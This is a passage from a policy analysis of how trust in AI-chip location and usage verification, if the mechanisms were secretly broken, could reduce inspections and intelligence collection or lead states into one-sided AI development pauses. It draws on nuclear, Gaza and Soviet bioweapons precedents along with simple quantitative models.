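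Visits to sites with clean reports also need to be unannounced. Rehman complains that the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a known timetable. A cheater who knows the date can move things before the auditor arrives. If chips are missing, the cheater would have to bring some in, perhaps borrowed from another site, which is harder but possible.

### Fleet Intelligence

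Nvidia has begun to build something like this system. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neocloud" providers (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

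Martin notes that the software is free. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, so they may not be able to tell apart two data centres in the same city. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

None of this reduces the number of inspections. If BIS auditors use the tool to choose which data centres to visit, and still visit some that look fine, it should make them more effective. The risk is that they read Fleet Intelligence reports in Washington instead of visiting. This is an obvious temptation, since BIS has 11 officers abroad and the system already covers 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia also has mixed motives, since it may lose a customer over a bad report.

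Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee about chips smuggled to China. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He said no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government. He did not offer the tool as a replacement for inspections, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, seemed unlikely to accept one. Scott asked whether such companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

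The most useful evidence from the hearing concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider that journalists suspect of diverting some 50,000 chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when Huang was asked why, he said inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had raised concerns: "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes." An inspector can notice that a host is nervous about a particular box, and faked location reports would not have removed that clue.

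The same case suggests that visits can mislead too. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, yet some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. If Warren is right, a physical count produced a false clean report that people relied on. An agency that replaces visits with pings may therefore be giving up less than it seems, at least where the visits are that poor.

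### Two nuclear cases

Nuclear inspectors have been through versions of both problems, and their history gives some idea of the scale.

Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared. Through the 1980s inspectors went regularly to the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where it should be. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. The programme ran for about ten years and employed thousands of people. It became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere.

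This happened without anyone breaking an instrument. The inspectors' findings about the declared material were broadly right, but governments took them as reassurance about the whole country. The effect was the same as in the example with 1,000 data centres, because the inspectors kept going to the places where there was least to find. The case also shows that a large secret can last ten years when routine checks find nothing wrong.

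The IAEA responded by seeking wider powers, including access to places a state had not declared. It then used those powers to justify fewer routine inspections. Under "integrated safeguards", which it introduced in the early 2000s, the agency can relax routine checks in a state once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The size of the cut depends on the facility. For spent reactor fuel, the agency's normal goal is to detect a diversion within three months, so inspectors visited a typical power reactor about four times a year. Under integrated safeguards, that goal can be extended to a year, and one yearly inspection plus some unpredictable ones can replace the four. This cuts inspections at a typical reactor by up to three quarters. The cut across a whole country is smaller because plants that handle material closer to bomb grade still need frequent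 visits.

This reasoning is sound if the state really has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium. Spent fuel can't be used in a bomb until the plutonium is extracted, so without such a plant there's less hurry to notice missing fuel. But if the conclusion about hidden plants is wrong, the state may have up to nine extra months before the next scheduled count of its fuel. The IAEA limits this risk by keeping some visits unpredictable and by basing its conclusion on more than one instrument. A government that cut its chip inspections because of clean pings would be taking a similar risk on much weaker evidence.

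Integrated safeguards also show that a cautious agency will cut inspections deeply when it has a technical reason and a tight budget. The IAEA's written procedures link good findings to fewer visits, so most of the cut is attributable to those findings. The same would probably be true under an AI treaty with a similar rule.

### Whether there is anything to cut

One could fairly object that the United States does too few chip inspections to lose many. Of 1,400 checks on goods of all kinds, the low hundreds or fewer may have been on AI chips. Most smugglers would not notice if BIS stopped checking AI chips.

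A mechanism might even lead to more inspections. Tao Burga told AI Frontiers, for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS cannot reliably tell where chips end up after export. Location alerts would give it a starting point and help it spend its limited time on the most likely cases. Alerts are useless if nobody follows them up, so a large number of them would strengthen the case for hiring.

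BIS is trying to hire, and in June 2025 its head wanted to raise the number of overseas officers from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The larger request for fiscal year 2027 would add 40 officers abroad (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*) and raise the total budget from $235 million to $450 million (Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Exports Controls Enforcement*). These plans coincide with the push for location checks, which suggests that officials don't yet see one as a reason to give up the other.

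The objection is mostly right about cuts from today's level, but it is weaker against the loss of inspections that would otherwise have been added. Suppose Congress would have paid for all 40 new officers, but decides that 20 are enough because the location reports are clean. At the present rate of 127 checks per officer, that means about 2,500 fewer checks a year, which is more than the total BIS does now. The number of inspections would still rise from today's level.

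ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) already urges Congress to make location verification "a core element" of strategic controls. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but a committee looking for savings may still find it persuasive.

More alerts would, if anything, make inspectors more likely to visit the wrong places, because each new alert gives them another reason to pass over sites with clean reports.

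### How much harm it does

For cuts, the attributable share *a* is probably between 0.1 and 0.3 in the near future, the lower part of the range suggested earlier, because there is little to cut and BIS is asking for more staff. For redirected visits, *a* is close to 1, since inspectors can't avoid companies with clean reports if there are no reports.

To estimate the yearly harm *h*, suppose that each of the rival's ten sites diverts 5,000 chips a year, for a total of 50,000, as in the earlier illustration of looser exports to third countries. An agency that never visits sites with clean reports finds an average of 0.2 of the rival's sites a year instead of one, so about 4,000 more diverted chips go undetected each year.

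The exposure time *t* depends on the inspections. If the agency spends its 43 spare visits on randomly chosen sites with clean reports, it has about a 49% chance each year of reaching at least one of the rival's sites, and it discovers the break after 2.1 years on average. If it doesn't make these visits, it can discover the break only when a random false alarm sends an inspector to one of the rival's sites. The chance of that is 18% a year, and the average wait is 5.5 years.

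If the agency redirects its visits, the reliance loss is therefore about 1 × 4,000 × 5.5 = 22,000 chips. If it cuts them and *a* is 0.2, the loss is 4,400. Both losses are smaller than the 50,000 chips in the third-country illustration.

They are also small compared with what the mechanism still achieves. It leads inspectors to 34 more ordinary smugglers a year than random visits would. If each diverts just 500 chips a year, together they divert 17,000, over four times the yearly harm. In this example, the lost inspections alone would make the broken mechanism worse than none only if one of the rival's sites did more than about 42 times as much damage as an ordinary smuggler's. That could happen, since smuggling operations vary enormously in size, but it would be unusual.

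Dropping the random visits does much more damage by prolonging the other effects of relying on the mechanism than it does directly. In the third-country illustration, about 17,000 chips a year reached the rival because the government trusted location reports. That comes to 35,000 chips over 2.1 years and 92,000 over 5.5 years. The extra 57,000 chips are more than twice the largest direct loss from the missing inspections. The difference would be smaller if someone other than an inspector, such as a journalist, a defector or an intelligence service, found the break first.

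## Less intelligence collection

Officials who trust the mechanism's clean reports might spend less on intelligence, or disbelieve what it finds. An intelligence service has a good chance of catching a rival that has secretly broken the mechanism, because it can look for hidden chips without the rival's help, whereas inspectors need the rival to let them in and chip reports come from hardware the rival owns.

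### What intelligence can find

Chip reports cover only the chips that send them. A rival could also keep smuggled older chips, or chips it made itself, in data centres it never declared.

A large data centre is hard to hide completely. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 60,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared images may show the waste heat. The rival also has to buy specialised equipment from somebody. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Only a few companies have built one before, so the state might have to tell one of them about the project.

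People are another source of intelligence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Breaking the mechanism also takes people, to search for flaws, tamper with chips or change a design at the factory. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know of a design change, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Any of these people might reveal what they know, as defectors did about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

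A careful state would involve few people, or even fewer if AI systems did the engineering, and watch them closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres, partly because a state could spread one training run over many sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 3.5 megawatts, which would not be unusual for a factory.

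Even false chip reports can make the search easier. A company that fakes the location of 20,000 H100s has to claim they are in some building, and an analyst can check whether that building draws 14 megawatts, but only if analysts are still looking.

Cuts to intelligence collection also hurt people outside the agency that makes them. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors rely on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites. Under an AI agreement, countries with weak intelligence services might trust the United States and China to watch each other. If either cut back, many governments would know less without having chosen to.

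### Why cuts hurt most when the reports are false

Suppose, with invented figures, that a working mechanism catches 95% of hidden projects and an intelligence service independently catches half. Together they miss 2.5%. If the government gives up the intelligence and the mechanism works, the share missed rises to 5%, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. If the mechanism is secretly broken and catches nothing, the same cut raises the share missed from 50% to 100%. That increase is 20 times as large, and the government can't tell from the mechanism's reports whether the mechanism is broken.

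### The Gaza barrier

On October 7, 2023, the armed group Hamas broke through Israel's barrier around Gaza, a reinforced concrete wall nearly 40 miles long, above and below ground, with cameras, sensors and remotely operated machine guns. Senior Israeli officers had believed that the barrier made infiltration almost impossible and so reduced the need for soldiers at the border bases, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *How years of Israeli failures on Hamas led to a devastating attack*.

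The Israeli military's own inquiry similarly found that confidence in the barrier led the army to station fewer troops along the border (Zitun, *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*). The regional command's worst case was an infiltration by about 70 attackers, but about 5,000 came. After an 11-day war in May 2021, the military had said that the underground barrier had reduced infiltration to a minimum, according to DW. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, also found that Israel had overestimated the barrier's strength (summarised in Michigan Public, 2025).

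Israel had also cut back on listening. About a year before the attack, its signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, stopped monitoring the hand-held radios of Hamas fighters because it considered this a waste of effort. The Times suggests that officials might have judged the unusual activity on the night before the attack differently if the monitoring had continued. But it does not connect the decision to the barrier. Another explanation is that the unit had for years concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and deliberately left the lower ranks alone, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. US agencies had also largely stopped collecting intelligence on Hamas, but this had little to do with sensors, because they were relying on Israel to manage the threat.

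Much else went wrong. Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas did not want a war, and Hamas encouraged that belief. Israel let Qatari money into Gaza, and Hamas spent some of it on its forces. Three months before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the military to focus on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. Ceasefire concessions had narrowed the zone closed to Palestinians along the fence from a kilometre to 100 metres (Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through*). A later military review blamed systemic breakdowns (The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7*).

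The barrier plausibly explains much of the cut in troops but little or none of the cut in eavesdropping. Gaza therefore supports the claim that a government will send fewer inspectors more strongly than the claim that it will collect less intelligence. The barrier also differed from a secretly broken chip mechanism because it did not falsely report that all was well, and the soldiers' screens went dark when Hamas destroyed the cameras and antennas.

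### When verification and intelligence feed each other

Verification improved US intelligence on Iraq in the 1990s, which at first seems to be the opposite of a reliance effect. UN inspectors searched for banned weapons in Iraq from 1991 until December 1998, and much of what US agencies knew about its weapons programmes came from the inspections. That knowledge went out of date after the inspectors left. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers, found that the analysis before the 2003 invasion relied heavily on information from before late 1998. The agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

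But the inspections had also let US agencies neglect their own collection. While the inspectors were in Iraq, the agencies did little to recruit sources on the weapons programmes, and they devoted much of their other collection to supporting military operations. After the inspectors left, the CIA had no sources on those programmes inside the country. This is closer to the danger with AI chips than anything that happened in Gaza, because the agencies relied on someone else's verification in place of their own intelligence. The neglect had other causes too, as Kerr and colleagues describe budget cuts after the Cold War and say that North Korea's and Iran's weapons programmes had higher priority than Iraq's until late 2002.

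The CIA could not repair the damage in more than four years. In June 2000 a study recommended new collection methods, and in September 2001 the CIA set up a task force. The new sources produced more than 400 reports, compared with 90 from human sources in 2000, but the agency never gained direct access to the weapons programmes. This was partly because there were no active programmes, but the CIA also had no source who could establish that.

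An agency can point a satellite at a new target fairly quickly, but it can take years to find someone with access to a secret project, win that person's trust and check what they report. Expertise is also slow to replace. Kerr and colleagues attribute much of the weak collection on Iraq to a decade of cuts among the managers who knew how to combine spies, satellite images and intercepted messages. They add that when agencies take specialists from regional offices for crisis task forces, the offices seldom get them back.

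Nuclear treaties have helped intelligence in similar ways. Since the 1980s, treaties between Washington and Moscow have required each side to share data about its forces and allow inspections to confirm it (Congressional Research Service, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Analysts could compare that data with satellite observations. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, allowed on-site inspections and also banned interference with spy satellites. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, said that from an intelligence perspective alone, the country was better off with New START (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation).

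A US intelligence official told The Washington Times (2010) that the inspections would "allow us to focus our resources on other targets right now". This is unusually direct evidence that an agency expected to move resources because of verification. But it is a single anonymous remark, made before the Senate had approved the treaty, and it does not show that any satellite was redirected. Opponents thought the United States would need more surveillance of Russia's weapons even with the treaty.

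New START expired in February 2026, and Russia had already halted inspections in 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* predicts that the loss will increasingly affect intelligence agencies on both sides. The formal bans on interfering with satellites ended with the treaty, as The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned they would. An AI agreement with a similar ban could give intelligence agencies a better view of data centres than they would have without an agreement, even if some chip reports were false.

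### Moving resources or dismissing evidence

Even if agencies move no money or staff to other targets, officials might dismiss what the agencies find because the chip reports are clean. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign company has diverted its chips. A source then tells her that the company's racks are empty, and she thinks this tip is ten times as likely if the chips are gone as if they are there. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 71%. If she also has a clean report from a mechanism she trusts completely, as in the earlier example with false alarms, her estimate starts at 1.3% and the tip raises it to only 11%. Even if she allows for a 10% chance that the mechanism is secretly broken, her estimate rises to only 27%.

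If the official investigates only when her estimate is above 50%, the clean report is enough to make her ignore the tip. That is reasonable if the mechanism works, but if it is secretly broken, she has ignored a useful tip because of a worthless report. A second, independent tip of the same strength would raise her estimate to 56% if she fully trusts the mechanism, so she would investigate after two tips instead of one.

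Policymakers seem to favour evidence that looks technical. Kerr and colleagues found that before the Iraq war, policymakers were receptive to technical analysis of weapons, which was wrong, and paid little attention to analysis of Iraqi politics and culture, which was largely right. A signed report with a measured distance may also look more solid than an informant's word.

Iraq is also a counterexample. UN inspectors returned for four months in 2002 and 2003, and the US and British governments ignored much of what they learned, according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. Both governments were already convinced that Iraq was hiding weapons, and verification failed to reassure them. Officials' existing beliefs therefore seem to heavily influence which evidence they dismiss.

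For AI chips, agencies seem more likely to dismiss evidence than to move resources away from intelligence collection, at least in the next few years. The United States has strong reasons to watch Chinese AI whatever the chips report. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification for chips. It also called for a new effort by the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies to enforce chip export controls, and for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The White House evidently saw location checks as an addition to intelligence, though the plan doesn't show how agencies later spent their money.

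Intelligence budgets can also shrink for reasons unrelated to chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* mentions funding cuts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Trust in chip reports could not have caused those cuts, because the government was not yet relying on any such reports.

Export officials face different pressures from the analysts who watch China. A company that wants a licence can show officials its clean reports, but an intelligence agency may not be able to share its evidence without exposing a source. That evidence will often be ambiguous too, such as signs that a warehouse is using more electricity than it should. An official who would like to approve the sale then has an easy reason to set the evidence aside.

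An intelligence agency is more likely to move resources away from countries such as Malaysia, where it might stop watching companies with clean reports while still watching China itself. It could also reassign analysts to another crisis after several quiet years under a treaty.

### How much harm it does

For moved money and staff, the attributable share *a* is probably between 0.05 and 0.2, because agencies have so many other reasons to watch a rival's AI and to cut budgets. For dismissed evidence, 0.3 to 0.6 seems more likely. Clean reports would give officials the reason to dismiss it, but commercial pressure would also contribute. Both ranges are judgments, since nobody has measured either effect.

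Weaker intelligence collection does most of its harm by delaying the discovery of a break. Suppose a service at full strength has a 30% chance each year of producing good evidence of the break, and halving its resources halves that chance. The table adds these assumptions to the earlier example of 1,000 foreign data centres and shows the average number of years until somebody discovers the break.

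| Intelligence | Inspectors visit some sites with clean reports | Inspectors visit only sites with bad reports |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Half strength | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Full strength, but officials act only on a second tip | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| None | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Intelligence matters much more once inspectors stop visiting sites with clean reports. Halving intelligence collection then delays discovery by about 0.9 years, compared with about 0.2 years if the random visits continue. Waiting for a second tip delays discovery by about 1.3 years.

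In the illustration of looser exports to third countries, about 17,000 chips a year reached the rival because of the mechanism. If *h* is 17,000 and *t* is the extra delay without random inspections, halving the intelligence lets through about 16,000 more chips, and waiting for a second tip lets through about 22,000 more. After multiplying by *a*, the reliance loss is roughly 800 to 3,000 chips for moved resources and 7,000 to 13,000 for dismissed evidence. Both ranges are well below the 50,000 chips in the original illustration. The loss could be far larger if the rival were hiding one big project that it could finish with an extra year.

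These figures only cover the time until the break is discovered. Officials can reopen a dismissed tip that same day, but an agency that has moved its people away may need another two to five years to rebuild, judging by Iraq. That brings the full exposure time for moved resources to more like five to eight years. The years after discovery should do less harm, because the government can tighten export controls and send inspectors long before the agency has rebuilt.

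Outsiders can observe almost none of this. The United States publishes only the totals of its intelligence budgets, and agencies don't announce which targets they have stopped watching. Israel's decision to stop monitoring Hamas's radios became public only after the attack, and its military and Shin Bet took about 17 months to publish their findings. A rival that secretly diverted chips would give nobody a comparable reason to investigate. Legislators with access to secret budgets could ask whether collection on a country had fallen since its chips began sending reports, but even they would have trouble counting the tips officials dismissed.

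## Pausing or disarming while a rival cheats

A government that trusts chip reports might stop building advanced AI, or give up a weapon, because the reports show that its rival has stopped too. If the rival has secretly broken the mechanism, only one side has stopped. The argument that this is worse than having no mechanism has four premises:

1. The state restrains itself only because it trusts the verification.
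2. The rival cheats and nobody sees it.
3. The cheating gives the rival a decisive lead.
4. The state can't make up that lead after it discovers the cheating.

If all four are true, the harm could be far greater than the harm from some leaked chips. But each is open to objections, and getting ahead by cheating in secret takes longer than it may seem.

### What the agreements ask states to give up

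Calls for a joint slowdown became common in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace. Obstacles to a slowdown include global competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

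In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would support a pause in frontier AI development only if it was verifiable, global and included China (Betz (2026), *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He called the chances "very low" but said "we should try" (International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026)). The US and Chinese governments are much further from a pause. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

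*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a sealed second processor to each AI chip, much like the Institute for Progress's design. If the risk of losing control of AI seemed acute, states could use these devices to promise, for a limited time, not to create models more capable than existing ones. The simplest agreement would cap the number of operations anyone may use to train a model. A stricter one would require several states to approve each large training run.

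The companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they do, and each state complies because the others would retaliate if it didn't. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the limits, and changing the rules requires digital signatures from all or most of the major states.

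A secret break does more damage under a ruleset, because a state that found a flaw affecting many chips could free its own chips from the rules and then veto any change to the rules that still bind everyone else. In some designs, it could also disable the other side's chips by refusing to sign routine updates.

A far more demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have states give up four things:

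- training any model with more than 10^24 operations
- training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, unless the treaty's authorities approve and monitor it
- keeping more than 16 H100-class chips together outside monitored sites
- research that would make general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI and that everyone would be deprived of some useful technology. They also say the political will for a halt doesn't exist, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeat this in the version published that July.

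At first, this treaty would hardly depend on chip reports. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, because a state could probably get around remote attestation if nobody knew where its chips were. But they also want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips later, partly to reduce the need for inspections. A secret break would therefore do more harm as the treaty matured.

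*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how a state could show that it has not carried out a forbidden training run. The state would keep a record of what its chips did, let the other side check the record, and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a large run. A state that had secretly broken the mechanism could record forbidden training as something harmless.

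### Whether restraint depends on verification

Many people who want a slowdown make it conditional on verification. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Anthropic, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, says a meaningful pause would require that each company "can verify that the others have actually stopped". If governments think the same way, most of their restraint would be due to verification.

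A government might also pause because it thinks the next generation of AI could escape human control, which is a reason to stop building it whatever its rival does. Its voters may want a slowdown too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

But a country that paused without its rival would probably not pause for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Few governments would keep to a pause once a rival had caught up.

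Even a treaty that needs verification may not need chip reports. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries, which suggests that some cooperation is possible without it. If a government would have signed the same treaty based on inspections and intelligence, the chip mechanism didn't cause its restraint.

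### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best-known case of a state disarming while its rival cheated involves biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for every country that joined, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme, which developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian.

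In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly raised its suspicions the next year but couldn't prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

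The case shows that a state can hide a very large forbidden programme for a long time. It also shows the disadvantage of restraint when the other side does not reciprocate. It doesn't show that a broken verification mechanism makes things worse, because there was no mechanism to break. Nixon had given up the weapons before the treaty existed, so the attributable share *a* was zero.

That disadvantage was also smaller than it might have been. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack, and its officials thought biological weapons had little military value. A state that paused AI would keep its nuclear weapons too, but they might protect it less. *International Security Applications* warns that a rival with far better AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance through advanced missile defence. It expects a guarantee against developing such technology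 to be extremely hard to verify, because some of the dangerous inventions can't be foreseen.

American restraint didn't convince the Soviet side either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had long believed the Americans were running a secret programme like his own. A state that has broken a chip mechanism might make the same mistake. It knows clean reports can be false, so it has less reason to believe the honest side's reports, and it can use its suspicion as another excuse to cheat.

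### Why a rival might cheat, and how it could hide

A rival that can break the mechanism may still decide not to. *International Security Applications* gives a simple model of that choice. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth U, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is p, and the state that cheats first wins with probability w, it should keep the agreement as long as

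U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

If U is 1.5 and p is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only when w is above 74%. If the other side would quickly discover the cheating and respond, w might be close to 50%, and the agreement would hold. If a secret break in the mechanism raises w to 90%, cheating is worth about 1.2, so a state that would have kept the agreement with a working mechanism now has a reason to violate it.

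The same inequality implies that even a perfect break would not tempt the state if p is above 1 − 1/U (one third in this example), because the race would be too dangerous to be worth winning. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/U, but that doesn't follow from its inequality.) A rival that seriously fears losing control of AI is therefore less likely to cheat, so it matters a great deal whether both governments share that fear.

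One way for a rival to cheat is to use chips that never report, such as smuggled chips or chips it claims to have lost. A state can't plausibly claim to have lost many. If it declares two million chips and says that 0.5% have gone missing, it gains only 10,000.

If the verification mechanism is secretly broken, a rival can also train a forbidden model on declared chips that falsely report permitted work. As with chips sold directly to a rival, every chip is in its place and draws the expected power, so intelligence services have few clues.

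People are harder to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their treaty would ban. The treaty would have states interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. But the Soviet programme also employed tens of thousands of people, and it took a defector to expose its scale.

### What 100,000 hidden chips could do

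Suppose the rival secretly uses 100,000 H100-class chips for a year. At full speed, each chip performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, in the number format common in AI training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. The total is

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.25 × 10^27 operations.

The cluster would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. In a year it would perform about 300 times as many operations as were used to train DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model from early 2025. That training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, according to figures in Scher and colleagues. The number of chips is also plausible, since their combined computing power is about 15% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025.

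The comparison with the largest runs of 2026 is less certain, because companies rarely publish how much computing their best models took. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, one of the largest estimates for any model up to then. The largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and if they kept growing at the lower rate, the largest run of 2026 took about 2 × 10^27 operations. The hidden cluster could do a little over 60% of that in a year, enough for a serious project but not enough to get ahead.

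#### How better algorithms change the comparison

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. If the rival's secret researchers keep up that pace while everyone else stops, each hidden run will achieve as much as one that began a year earlier and used three times as many operations.

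The table assumes that the best model at the start of the pause took 2 × 10^27 operations to train, and that each hidden run lasts a year. The second column shows how many operations it would take to match the hidden run using the algorithms known when the pause began. The last column converts the rival's lead into months of progress at the pre-pause rate. Each year before the pause, the number of operations grew fourfold and algorithms became three times as good, for a combined twelvefold gain.

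| When the hidden run starts | What it is worth | Compared with the best model before the pause | Rival's lead when it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 1.25 × 10^27 | 0.6 times | none |
| After one year | 3.75 × 10^27 | 1.9 times | 3 months |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^28 | 5.6 times | 8 months |
| After three years | 3.4 × 10^28 | 17 times | 14 months |

After four years of cheating, the rival is only 14 months ahead of where everyone stood when the pause began. If the pause started in January 2027, the rival would be at the level in early 2031 that an open race would have reached by about March 2028. If the rival had been six months behind at the start, its lead would be about eight months.

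The actual leads could be shorter. The threefold rate comes from a period when many companies and universities published their research and had far more chips for experiments than a secret project would. Such a project would have to divide its chips between experiments and training, and few outside ideas would reach it during a ban on research.

They could also be too short. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI is already speeding up AI development, so progress may now be faster than the 2024 estimate. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold by itself. A discovery of that size, made just before the first hidden run, would give the rival a lead of about seven months as soon as the run finished.

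Better algorithms also make cheating easier to hide. At the threefold annual rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years, few enough that the building housing them could pass for an ordinary factory.

#### Whether the lead would be decisive

A lead of 14 months is decisive only if the rival can use it to do something the other side can't undo. That may be possible, mainly because AI may begin to improve itself. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 whose median dates for AI automating AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. They say such systems might produce far more capable AI within months or a few years. If the rival passes that point while everyone else is paused, a modest lead could grow too fast for anyone to catch up.

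Without such a feedback loop, the lead seems less alarming. The rival can't sell access to its secret model or use it openly without revealing that it cheated, but it could still use the model quietly for cyberattacks, weapons design or more AI research.

### Detecting the violation in time

Arms-control negotiators have long accepted that verification can't catch everything. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles, told the US Senate in 1988 that verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. A few hidden missiles may not matter between countries that have thousands, but a few hundred might.

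By this standard, the day the rival passes 10^24 operations matters much less than the day its hidden models give it a dangerous advantage. If an eight-month lead is dangerous, discovery and response together can take up to three years, according to the table. In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, discovery took 1.6 years on average with random inspections and full intelligence collection, but 5.5 years with neither. Those checks could therefore determine whether the agreement meets Nitze's standard.

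A secretly broken mechanism makes it hard to judge beforehand whether an agreement meets the standard. The negotiators may reasonably expect the mechanism to expose forbidden training within days, and conclude that the agreement easily meets the standard. If the mechanism is broken, they have to wait for an inspector, a spy or a defector to expose the training.

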